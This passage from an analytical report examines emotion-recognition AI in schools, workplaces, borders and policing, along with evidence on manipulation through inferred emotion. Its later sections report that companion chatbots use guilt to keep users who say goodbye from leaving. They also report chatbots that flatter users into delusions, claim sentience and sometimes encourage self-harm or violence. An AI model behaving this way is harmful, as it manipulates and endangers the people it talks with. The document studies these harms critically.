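Emotion-monitoring systems in schools are often said to measure attention as well as mood. In 2018, Hangzhou No. 11 High School in China installed classroom cameras that scanned students every 30 seconds. Software from the camera maker Hikvision sorted their facial expressions into seven types and logged whether they were reading, writing, listening or slumped over a desk. One student told Chinese reporters that they no longer dared to be distracted, because it felt as if mysterious eyes were always watching. But a student who keeps still and faces the board isn't necessarily following the lesson, so students may mainly have learned to look attentive.

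4 Little Trees, a Hong Kong product, analyses students' faces through their webcams while they study at home. CNN reported in 2021 that the number of schools using it had grown from 34 to 83 in a year. In 2022, the news site Protocol described a system that Intel and Classroom Technologies were developing to tell teachers when students in online lessons seemed bored, distracted or confused. For its training data, psychologists, rather than the students themselves, had labelled the students' expressions in videos, so the system learned to identify which students look bored to a psychologist.

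An American teacher told Roemmich and colleagues that her employer analysed her voice and expressions during remote lessons as part of her performance metrics. She said managers used the results to "coach" teachers on how they ought to feel about their lesson plans, and warned them that they might not be rehired.

### Stations, borders and police

Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's railway infrastructure, tested AI cameras at eight stations, including London Euston and Manchester Piccadilly. Much of the trial was about safety and crime. But Wired reported in 2024, citing documents obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, that images of passengers near ticket barriers were also sent to Amazon's Rekognition software, which estimated their age, sex and possible emotions. According to the documents, the results could help measure passenger satisfaction and raise advertising revenue.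 The head of Purple Transform, a company that worked on the trial, said the emotion analysis had stopped during the tests and that the system had stored no images while it was running. That limits the harm to privacy, but passengers still had no practical way to refuse.

Private events have used similar technology. In February 2020, 24 discreet cameras scanned the faces of people at a conference in Liverpool, according to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*. The supplier, Zenus, had tested its software partly by asking people how they felt when they were photographed, which is a better check than whether the software agrees with observers. Its claim that the software also works on people wearing masks is less credible, because a mask hides the mouth.

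The EU-funded iBorderCtrl project, which ran from 2016 to 2019, tried to detect lies using the same idea behind emotion inference, that small facial movements reveal an inner state. Travellers answered questions from an animated border guard while a webcam recorded their faces, and the software calculated how likely they were to be lying. The project ran pilots with volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. A reporter for The Intercept who tried the test in 2019 answered honestly, but the software judged four of her sixteen answers to be false. One person's result can't establish an error rate, but an early test of the underlying technology on 32 people found it was right about 75% of the time.

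The most serious allegation concerns Xinjiang, the region of China where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. In 2021, a software engineer told the BBC anonymously that he had installed emotion-detection cameras in police stations there. He said that officers strapped Uyghurs into restraint chairs for the tests, and that the software showed the results as a pie chart, with red for a negative or anxious state of mind. He showed the BBC photographs of five detainees who he said had been tested. China's embassy in London did not respond directly to the claims, which rest largely on his account. If the claims are true, better software would have made little difference, because anyone strapped into a chair in a police station is likely to be anxious, whether or not they have done anything wrong.

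Governments can also monitor emotion through people's online posts. In 2023, the news site 404 Media reported that US Customs and Border Protection had bought software from Fivecast, which advertised it as detecting "sentiment and emotion" in such posts. The purchase does not show that officials ever acted on an emotion score. But the weaknesses of text analysis matter more at a border than in market research, because an officer could stop a traveller whose joke the software scored as anger, and the traveller may never learn why.

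Social media monitoring can also be intended to help people. In 2014, the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched Radar, an app that scanned the tweets of people its users followed and alerted the users to signs of distress. The people whose tweets it scanned had not signed up and were not told. Critics pointed out that a bully could use the app to learn when a victim was most vulnerable, and the charity suspended it after just over a week.

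### How monitoring becomes covert

People can see a camera without knowing that it is monitoring their emotions. The simplest way to monitor emotions covertly is to add software to existing cameras. *WELD* (2025) describes several years of facial-expression data from staff at one organisation, collected by "piggybacking on existing security infrastructure". It argues that this method avoids relying on memory, as surveys do, or on people to charge, wear and calibrate sensors. But those tasks also give people a chance to notice the monitoring and refuse it. The staff may well have agreed to this research, but the same method would work without their agreement.

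A company that records calls to settle disputes can easily run voice analysis on the archive later. Roemmich and colleagues note that employers can feed existing data into emotion software without telling anyone, which makes the practice hard to study. Nine of the 15 workers they interviewed did not know whether their employer did this.

Staff who know that their employer keeps their written messages may still not expect software to score those messages for resentment. A general notice about AI may not help. KQED's *California's New AI 'Bossware' Laws Are About to Take Effect* (2026) describes a nurse who assesses patients by telephone for Kaiser Permanente and worries about AI software running in the background of her calls. A worker in her position can be aware of the software without knowing what it infers.

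Emotion scores could also reach people who know nothing about how the software produced them. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *‘Bossware’ Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data* describes a study of nine widely used workplace monitoring platforms and where their data goes. The study concerns worker data in general, but an emotion score stored with that data could be shared in the same way.

The October 2026 report *Bossware Comes to California* collected evidence from 25 workers in fields such as health care, warehousing, software and cleaning. In *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026), Víctor Sánchez, who directs one of the organisations behind the report, said the secret tracking of workers' emotions was among the scariest things they had learned. A few weeks earlier, California's governor had signed AB 1883, which bans much of this tracking. The organisations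 behind the report are campaigning for stricter rules, and 25 accounts cannot establish how common the practice is. Workers can also describe only the secret monitoring they have found out about.

### What workers report

Roemmich and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of workers under emotion monitoring. In 2021 they interviewed 15 American adults for about 90 minutes each. Six, including three customer service representatives, knew that their employer inferred their emotions. The other nine imagined that their workplace's existing monitoring could also infer emotions. The researchers advertised for workers who knew of any monitoring by their employer. They left emotion out of the advertisement to avoid attracting only people with strong opinions.

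The workers with direct experience described constant effort. When one customer service representative did not sound "perky enough", the software prompted her in a whisper to smile more. She said that being monitored "drains the snot out of [her]". The monitored teacher lowered her voice and controlled her face so that the software would not detect stress or her disagreement with an automated lesson plan. Sociologists call this emotional labour, the work of producing or suppressing feelings because a job requires it. The teacher did it both for her employer and to keep her real feelings private.

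If workers mask their feelings, the data also becomes less useful to the employer. A system meant to find stressed teachers will instead record how well they hide stress, and the teachers with the most to lose have the strongest reason to hide it.

Workers also became careful about what they said to one another. One worker at a call centre that analysed webcam recordings said that staff complained about the system only in person, so that the company would not record their complaints. He said that his employer had asked for consent, but that everyone felt obliged to sign to keep their job. One colleague who was unwilling to sign left.

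In the most damaging case, a healthcare aide described what happened to a pregnant colleague. The software detected negative emotions, and the employer complained that the colleague was not warm enough with patients. She felt forced to disclose her pregnancy to explain the readings. The employer then told her to improve or quit, and she eventually left. This account is second-hand, but it illustrates how over-inference in the privacy sense can do harm even if the readings were accurate.

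*Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023), a larger survey, found similar fears in written answers from 395 American adults. Of these, 289 came from a sample chosen to resemble the US population. The survey recruited the other 106 to include more people of colour, transgender and non-binary people, and people with experience of mental illness. About 32% of participants saw no benefit to themselves, 51% raised privacy concerns, and 36% worried that employers would accept wrong inferences at face value. A third feared unfair decisions about their jobs. One participant expected to spend "a massive amount of energy masking", even alone in an office.

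Before writing these answers, participants had considered ways emotion inference might help them, such as by supporting their wellbeing. That should have made them more favourable, so the 32% is unlikely to result from questions slanted against the technology. But most were predicting how they would react, and people often get used to things they expect to dislike. Because of the extra recruitment, the percentages also do not describe American workers as a whole.

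Job seekers have similar worries. Andalibi and colleagues interviewed 14 Americans whose job interviews had used emotion inference. These job seekers feared that women would have to smile more than men to score well, and that companies would sell or leak the software's conclusions. Some displayed emotions in ways that felt unnatural, hoping for a better score. The only thing they liked was being able to record their answers at home at a convenient time, which doesn't require emotion inference.

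Almost all this evidence comes from one research group and from self-reports. None of these studies compared similar workers with and without emotion monitoring, so they can't show how much stress it adds. The nearest substitute is research on electronic monitoring in general. Ravid, White and colleagues (2022) pooled results from 94 samples, with more than 23,000 people, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes*. Monitoring had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01) and a small one with stress (0.11), so its average effect on stress seems real but modest. Emotion monitoring could be worse than average, because a worker's face can be monitored even between tasks, when there is no typing to record. California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* identifies non-stop tracking as strongly linked to poor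 mental health.

About 70% of people in a Pew Research Center survey opposed emotion recognition at work, according to InternetUA. *Feeling unheard*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, reports that people of colour are generally more comfortable with the technology than white people, except in settings such as public spaces and job interviews. In both settings, a stranger with power over someone may see a false reading of anger.

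### The case for safety and wellbeing

Employers have a good case for monitoring driver fatigue, because a drowsy driver can kill people who never agreed to the risk. Haulage companies already use cameras with software from Visage Technologies to look for tired or distracted drivers. Fitzharris, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied commercial drivers whose cab cameras detected long eye closures. Compared with silent recording, an alarm in the cab cut these fatigue events by about 66%, and an alarm combined with feedback to the employer cut them by about 95%. The reductions are large, although the study counted fatigue events, not crashes. The larger drop with employer feedback also gives employers a reason to want the data themselves rather than leave it with the driver.

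That argument doesn't extend far beyond fatigue, since a scowl is weak evidence of anger and most angry people don't hurt anyone. A supervisor in a factory with dangerous machinery told Roemmich and colleagues that she could see the value of detecting tiredness, but feared the same technology would misread her face. People often thought she looked stern or upset when she was happy.

A more ambitious argument for monitoring is that it could improve workers' wellbeing. In HCAMag's *Can AI really measure how your employees feel?*, Ani Huang of the CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources at large companies, says the technology might identify people who need help "before it's gotten to a really bad place". Huang would prefer signals about teams to reports on individuals, and thinks employers should tell staff exactly how they use the data. Some workers in the survey by Corvite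 and colleagues also hoped for support with their wellbeing. People in distress don't always ask for help, so there is a real need for other ways to notice them.

Huang also calls AI "a new tool for an existing practice". The practice is indeed old, as American employers were using interviews and surveys to probe workers' hidden feelings in the 1920s. But that history does not make each new method acceptable. Lie detectors had become so common by the late 1970s that Congress banned most private employers from using them in 1988.

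There is little evidence that emotion inference improves workers' wellbeing. Roemmich and colleagues concluded that claims that it improves organisations' results were not scientifically well established. Jeffrey Stanton, a professor at Syracuse University, thinks cameras that track expressions could be useful if employers involve workers in the decision and never use the results for "negative feedback".

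Another option is to keep the data away from the employer. In *MindMirror*, Luo, Wang and Wang (2026) built a support tool that infers a computer worker's state and stores its session records on the worker's own machine. This removes much of the fear of being judged, but it doesn't make the inferences more accurate. They tested the tool's emotion model on 6,767 images of facial expressions but asked only six workers for feedback, so it is still unknown whether the tool helps anyone.

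### Searching for distress among 10,000 staff

Suppose an employer wants to find out which of its 10,000 staff are in distress, and 2% of them (200 people) are. The software flags 80% of those in distress (its sensitivity) and doesn't flag 90% of everyone else (its specificity). These numbers are invented, and the two accuracy rates are better than most of the results for faces and text described earlier.

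| | In distress | Not in distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The software flags 160 people correctly and 980 wrongly, so only 14% of those it flags are in distress. With *p* for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity and *c* for specificity, the general formula is

share of flags that are correct = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

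Here the share of flags that are correct is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), or 0.14. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are 49 times as many people who are not in distress as people who are. Specificity would have to rise to about 98.4% for half the flags to be correct.

Rarer states are even harder to detect. If 1% of travellers at a border lied, 100 in every 10,000 would be liars. A lie detector that was right 75% of the time about both liars and honest people would flag 75 of those liars, along with 2,475 honest travellers. About 3% of the people it flagged would be lying.

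False alarms may do little harm if a flag leads only to an offer of help. Flagged employees are seven times as likely to be in distress as the average employee, so the flags could help a company with only a few counsellors decide whom to call first. But if the help is just a message with a support line's number, the company could send it to all 10,000 employees. That would reach all 200 people in distress, including the 40 the software missed, without monitoring anyone.

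Repeated scans make false alarms more common. If the software scanned everyone once a month and its errors were independent, about 72% of the staff who were never in distress would get at least one false flag within a year. In practice, the software would probably misread the same people repeatedly, such as the supervisor with the stern face. Fewer people would then get a false flag, but those who did would build up a record that looked like a lasting problem.

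The team signals Huang prefers protect individuals better, but false alarms can also hide a rise in distress across a team. In a department of 500, the same software would flag about 57 people when 2% were in distress and about 64 if distress doubled to 4%. Chance could easily move the count by seven from one scan to the next, so a manager watching the total might not notice that twice as many people needed help.

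## Can inferred emotions be used to manipulate people?

Manipulation becomes possible when somebody uses an inferred feeling to change what a person does, for example by offering a loan on the evening an app infers that its user is anxious about money. An employer that monitors its staff's moods, by contrast, may do nothing with the results. There is good evidence that software can influence people's feelings and use emotional appeals to keep them talking, but much less that inferring a person's emotion makes the influence stronger.

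### Manipulation, persuasion and responsiveness

Unlike other ways of responding to feelings, emotional manipulation bypasses a person's judgement. Suppose a tenant tells a chatbot late at night that she is frightened of being evicted. The chatbot might answer in short, calm sentences and put the most urgent step first. This is helpful responsiveness, because it adapts to her fear to help with her problem. It might also urge her to see a housing adviser this week because the deadline for answering her landlord is close. This is persuasion, because it gives her a reason she can check and reject. If it told her that she would lose her home unless she bought the premium version tonight, that would be manipulation, because it would be using her fear to stop her from checking the claim.

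Persuasion can still appeal to emotion without being manipulative. A charity that shows donors a hungry child means to cause pity, but the pity fits the facts and helps donors see why the money matters. Tailoring isn't manipulative in itself either, because a model that answers the particular reasons someone gives for a belief engages their judgement rather than bypassing it. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) cites an experiment in which personalised conversations with a language model weakened the convictions of 2,190 conspiracy believers by about 20%, and the effects lasted two months.

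Some cases are harder to classify. An app that makes patients feel guilty about skipping a tablet may improve their health, but it is manipulating them if the guilt stops them from thinking about side effects, though the manipulation may be justified. Manipulation in this sense can also be unintentional. If a company rewards a system for long conversations, the system may learn guilt-inducing replies that no employee wrote or wanted.

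### The inference-response loop

A system that uses inferred emotions to influence people repeatedly infers a person's emotional state, chooses what to say or when to say it, observes the response, and updates its estimate of what works.

A shopping app might detect that a user is scrolling after midnight and lingering on posts about break-ups, and infer that she is lonely. It could then send her a discount, send something else, or save the discount for another evening. It would record whether she opens the message, buys something or closes the app. If she buys something, the app would become more likely to send the same offer the next time she, or anyone else, behaves similarly.

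An app can use inferred emotions to manipulate people even if the inferences are wrong. If late-night scrolling predicts purchases, an app that targets late-night scrollers with offers will profit whether they are lonely, bored or looking for a birthday present. With enough recorded responses, it can stop labelling users as lonely and choose offers directly from their behaviour. The high error rates of emotion inference are therefore only a partial protection against manipulation.

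A system can also learn which kind of message to choose. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave language models a set of persuasion strategies from psychology and found that none was best in every context. They then trained models on pairs of better and worse answers to pick the strategy that suited the context, and the models became more persuasive. But the targets were other language models, which may not respond as people do.

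A chatbot doesn't need a separate emotion classifier to run this loop. A language model generates each reply from the whole conversation, including the user's word choice, punctuation and tone. It replies differently to "Fine. Whatever." than to "Great, thanks!" because people answer those messages differently in its training text. The user's next answer, whether warmer or colder, then becomes part of the input for the following reply. The model never has to output the label "annoyed", so there may be no label for an auditor to inspect.

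Between conversations, the updating happens more slowly, through training. Companies train chatbots partly on which replies people prefer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) links this training to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and echo their beliefs.

The loop also depends on people reacting to software socially. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) compare this reaction to seeing faces in clouds and call it "linguistic pareidolia". Fluent, emotional language gives the impression of a mind behind it, and that impression may persist even when people know they are talking to a program. Researchers had noticed something similar with ELIZA, an early chatbot whose users credited it with far more understanding than it had.

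### Facebook and its users' moods

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports an experiment in which Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012 to test whether emotions spread online. Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from the relevant list. For one group, Facebook hid some of their friends' positive posts, and for another, it hid some of the negative ones. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out of any given viewing of the feed. For two control groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random.

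People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word and 0.4 more negative words per thousand in their own updates. Those who saw fewer negative posts used 0.7 fewer negative words and 0.6 more positive ones per thousand. These effects had a Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, of 0.001 to 0.02. Even the largest effect would move an average person only from the 50th percentile to about the 51st.

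The experiment also measured emotion only through the words people posted. People who saw fewer cheerful posts may have written less cheerfully because they had fewer such posts to imitate or respond to. Kramer and colleagues reply that imitation alone cannot explain why people who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive words. That is a fair point, but a change in wording is still indirect evidence of a change in mood.

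Facebook classified the emotion in friends' posts and hid posts regardless of how the person reading them felt, so its experiment also did not test manipulation based on a reader's inferred emotions. The result is evidence that a platform can slightly shift what people express, and perhaps what they feel, without inferring anyone's mood.

Facebook treated users' acceptance of its data policy as informed consent. In an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), Inder Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that published the paper, accepted that a private company did not have to follow the US government's rules for research on people. But he was concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

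In May 2017, the newspaper The Australian reported on a leaked Facebook document about young people's moods. *Leaked document shows Facebook targeting 'insecure' youth* (Cabulea, 2017) says the document suggested that Facebook meant to sell its analysis to advertising partners. The Conversation reports that the document covered 6.4 million young people at school, university and work, and that Facebook claimed it could tell when they felt "stressed", "anxious", "useless" or a "failure".

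Facebook's reply, *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), called the story misleading and denied offering "tools to target people based on their emotional state". It said that the data was anonymous and aggregated and that no one had used the analysis to target advertisements, but admitted that the research had not gone through the company's normal review. Even if all of this is accurate, aggregated data can still help advertisers exploit feelings. An advertiser who knows that teenagers tend to feel low on a particular evening can schedule a campaign for that evening without targeting any individual.

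The whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams made a more serious allegation to the US Senate in April 2025. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, she said the company had told advertisers when teenagers were depressed so that they could time their advertisements. For example, she suggested that advertisers might see a girl deleting a selfie as a good moment to sell her a beauty product. US senator Chuck Grassley cited her claims and the 2017 story in a letter to Meta, Facebook's owner. Her account contradicts the company's denial. If it is true, the company helped advertisers with the first two steps of the loop, but this would not show that teenagers bought more because of the timing.

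### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer users a simulated friend or partner. Many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extra purchases, so they benefit when people stay longer. De Freitas and colleagues examined what happens when a user says goodbye, because the user's wish to leave is then unusually clear. In three sets of chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share was above half in some of the longest ones.

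The researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply used emotion to keep the user from leaving. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the 1,000 replies did, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no such replies.

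About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion. These replies came after only four exchanges with a scripted user, so they were probably the apps' default behaviour rather than a reaction to one person's vulnerability. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether developers had instructed the models to write such replies or the models had learned to produce them in training.

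They then tested the effect of these tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person talked to a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye when told to, and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply in that experiment was slightly different.

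| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

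All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply did. Hinting that there was one more thing to say led to almost 16 times as many messages, but the ratio is high partly because hardly anyone wrote again after the neutral reply. People who got the hint stayed about 80 seconds longer. Participants also said goodbye because they were instructed to, so they may have been less eager to leave than real users who had decided to log off.

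The reasons people stayed support calling these tactics manipulative. When the companion hinted at one more thing, people kept writing out of curiosity, while several of its other replies made them angry enough to write back and object. Enjoyment did not explain the extra messages. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to go. Many were polite about it, including one participant who offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST" after the companion "grabbed" their arm.

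In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it does not depend on a long relationship. The hint also did not make people more likely to say they would quit, complain publicly or want the company sued. A company that watched only complaints and cancellations would have little reason to drop the hint, even though it was the most effective tactic. The EU's ban on manipulative AI and China's rules on humanlike services would also be hard to apply to it, because most people would not notice any harm to report.

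### Harmful chatbot conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 users who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had. All the logs contained signs of delusional thinking, and one user had died by suicide. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly describes the messages as over 391,000 conversations, which makes the evidence sound much broader than it is.

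A language model labelled every message for 28 kinds of behaviour, and its labels agreed moderately with people's (0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5%, the chatbot described the user or their ideas as having grand importance, such as by telling one user that an idea could become "multibillion-dollar IP".

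After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was also 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. A chatbot that adapts to tone without a separate classifier could be expected to behave this way. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages.

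These correlations don't establish that the chatbots' affection kept people talking, because people who were already deeply absorbed may have been more likely both to declare love and to keep writing. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of unharmed users, so the logs cannot show whether such flattery is unusual. The users were volunteers who believed a chatbot had harmed them, so the study is useful for learning what such cases look like but not how common they are.

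The chatbots' replies to people in crisis were inconsistent. When users expressed suicidal thoughts (69 messages), the chatbots acknowledged their feelings about 66% of the time, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help about 56% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated selfharm about 10% of the time. When users expressed violent thoughts (82 messages), the chatbots discouraged violence about 17% of the time and encouraged it about a third of the time. One passage of the study also gives 17% for encouragement, but its introduction and detailed results give a third.

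In these cases, the users had stated their feelings outright, so better emotion inference would have added nothing important when someone wrote that they wanted to die or to kill. Some of the worst replies were failures to help rather than manipulation. But flattery that discourages a person from testing a delusion bypasses their judgement, even if nobody designed it to.

Ifländer and colleagues argue that much of this harm builds up over weeks or months through messages that may each look acceptable, so tests of single replies will miss it. They also worry that people could gradually become estranged from their own feelings.

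### Does inferring the emotion make the difference?

A system can influence people's feelings without inferring them, so evidence of influence does not show that inference made it stronger. Facebook hid posts without considering the reader's mood. In the companion-app experiment, each person received a randomly chosen reply. The users in the harmful conversations often said what they felt, so the system may not have had to infer it. To isolate the effect of emotion inference, researchers need to compare messages tailored to a person's inferred emotional state with equally well-written untailored messages.

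Such comparisons are rare. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed research on persuasion by language models and found only one study that explicitly personalised its messages, whether to emotion or anything else.

The closest test so far is by Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset with sensors and held four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes each. In every conversation, GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion the person held, on subjects such as education or the cost of living. In two conversations, it also received heart rate and pupil size data at each turn, with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone to suit it, and not mention the signals. The participants learned about this only after the second conversation.

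While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without them. Over the whole experiment, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without (26%). On average, opinions moved 0.57 points further with sensing on a seven-point scale, but with so few people, the true figure could plausibly be from 0.06 to 1.07.

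The effect is striking, but the model received the signals and the instruction to adapt together. Let *Y*ₒwₙ be the average rating when the model adapts to the participant's own signals, and *Y*ₙₒₙₑ the rating when it gets neither signals nor instructions. Now imagine a third condition, *Y*ₒₜₕₑᵣ, in which the model gets the same instructions but another person's signals. Then

*Y*ₒwₙ − *Y*ₙₒₙₑ = (*Y*ₒwₙ − *Y*ₒₜₕₑᵣ) + (*Y*ₒₜₕₑᵣ − *Y*ₙₒₙₑ)

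The first bracket is the effect of responding to this person's own signals. The second is the effect of telling the model to adapt its tone at all, even to irrelevant data. The 1.42 points are the sum of the two, and because the experiment had no third condition, nobody knows how much each contributed.

There are signs that the second part could be large. With sensing on, about 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off. Participants may have found the chatbot more persuasive simply because it was more assertive. In a preliminary test, judges noticed emotional adaptation in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both signals and instructions, but in only 38 when it had the instructions alone. The signals changed what the model wrote, but another person's heart rate might have changed it just as much. Wei and colleagues caution that their result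 is not evidence that the chatbot recognised emotions accurately.

Once participants knew about the sensing, its advantage in rated persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. But there was no clear sign that the chatbot using it moved their opinions any less. One person who knew about the signals still "couldn't really tell what it was doing with" them. Because everyone learned about the sensing halfway through, tiredness or practice may explain some of the change. If the pattern holds in a larger experiment, telling people about emotion inference would make them think less of the chatbot's arguments without making them any harder to influence.

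Other kinds of tailoring have been tested more often. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which 900 people faced either GPT-4 or a human persuader. GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had a success rate of 64.4%, and its odds of persuading were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such information. These appear to be the same result in two forms, since odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 64.4%. The information was demographic rather than emotional, and the comparison changes both the persuader and the information available, so it cannot show how much the information contributed.

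As its title indicates, *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) suggests that replies to hostile posts can be more persuasive when they are adapted to context. This makes it more plausible that some tailoring works, but knowing what a conversation is about is different from knowing how the other person feels.

### Are the effects too small to matter?

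Sceptics can point to two large experiments, both led by Kobi Hackenburg and cited by Wei and colleagues, in which political messages tailored to particular people did hardly better than strong generic ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* found that language models wrote more effective donation appeals than people did at every level of personalisation, so their advantage did not depend on tailoring. In other experiments that Wei and colleagues cite, a chatbot's emotional language changed how much people trusted it and how much empathy they felt, but did not consistently change how much they donated.

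Errors in emotion inference weaken tailoring further. Suppose that a generic advertisement persuades 3% of everyone who sees it, while one written for lonely people persuades 6% of them but only 2% of others (these numbers are invented). If a share *q* of the people a system labels lonely really are lonely, the second advertisement persuades this share of those it reaches:

0.06*q* + 0.02(1 − *q*)

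It does better than the generic advertisement only if *q* is above 25%. At 28%, the share of correct labels in the earlier scowl-reading camera example, it would persuade 3.1%, which is barely an improvement. At 60%, the precision that Sun and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 on negative emotions, it would persuade 4.4%. A company that doubts its emotion labels might do better to spend on a stronger generic message.

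One reply is that small effects add up across many people. Kramer and colleagues made this argument about their own results and estimated that in early 2013 even a *d* of 0.001 would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day on Facebook. If tailoring persuaded one more person in a thousand, a campaign that reached 50 million people would persuade 50,000 more. An experiment with a few hundred participants would be unlikely to detect such an effect, but it could be worth a lot to an advertiser or a political party.

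Repetition could matter even more, because a companion app or a social network reaches the same person every day. If tailoring gave each user an extra 0.1% chance per day of making a purchase they would later regret, and the days were independent, about 31% of users would make at least one such purchase within a year. But people also learn, and a message like "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" may work the first time but irritate them by the tenth. The Facebook experiment lasted a week, and the experiments on companions and heart rate lasted less than an hour per person, so none of them tested whether the effects grow or fade over months.

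The effects may also be concentrated in a few people. Ifländer and colleagues cite the case of a teenager who died by suicide after a recommendation system had shown them more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content. One case cannot show how often this happens, and a system can recommend such content based on clicks alone, without inferring that the user is in despair. But the tiny average change that Facebook measured could reflect a tiny change in everyone or a serious change in a few people and none in most, and its published averages don't show which.

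## Would more accurate systems be safer?

More accurate emotion inference could reduce the unfair treatment that errors cause, but it also gives more power to anyone who uses it to monitor or manipulate people. *Unlocking the Emotional World of Visual Media* (2023), an overview of emotion recognition by researchers in the field, warns that once recognition becomes highly accurate, "our emotions will not be private anymore", and anyone who wants to hide a feeling will have to learn to move without revealing it.

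### What accuracy changes

A more accurate system attributes fewer feelings to people who don't have them, which reduces over-inference in the evidential sense, but it also uncovers more feelings that people chose not to disclose, which makes over-inference in the privacy sense worse.

Cultural bias shrinks only if accuracy improves for the groups that a system misreads. A higher average score can hide a lack of progress for those groups, as happened when SpanEmo wrongly detected anger in African American tweets. Even if a system were equally accurate for everyone, people could still use it to discriminate. For example, a police force could use it to monitor only one minority.

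Greater accuracy makes the data more valuable, which gives employers and shops more reason to collect it, and it does not make monitoring less covert. It could also weaken one of the few defences workers have, which is hiding their emotions. The monitored teacher who lowered her voice to hide her stress could not have protected herself that way from a system that still detected it.

More accurate systems would probably make manipulation more effective. In the earlier example of an advertisement for lonely people, raising the share of correct labels from 28% to 98% would raise the share of people persuaded from 3.1% to 5.9%. A crisis service could use the same improvement to find people who need help, so the effect of greater accuracy depends on who uses the system and why.

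### A manager's dashboard

Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, 100 of whom resent their managers, and a dashboard flags anyone it considers resentful. At first it is wrong about 40% of people, whether they are resentful or not. After an upgrade, it is wrong about 2%. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Wrong 40% of the time | Wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Resentful staff flagged | 60 | 98 |
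| Other staff flagged | 360 | 18 |
| Total flagged | 420 | 116 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 14% | 84% |

If managers deny a promotion to everyone the dashboard flags, the upgrade prevents a lot of harm. The number of people denied a promotion falls from 420 to 116, and the number denied one over a feeling they don't have falls from 360 to 18.

But managers may not treat the two versions alike. Six out of seven flags from the old dashboard are wrong, and a manager who knows the staff may soon ignore them. If managers act on fewer than about 28% of the old flags but on all of the new ones, the upgrade harms more people in total. The upgrade also exposes 38 more people who really are resentful, perhaps over unpaid overtime, but have done nothing wrong. The 18 people it still misreads will find it harder to object, because the manager can reply that the dashboard is nearly always right.

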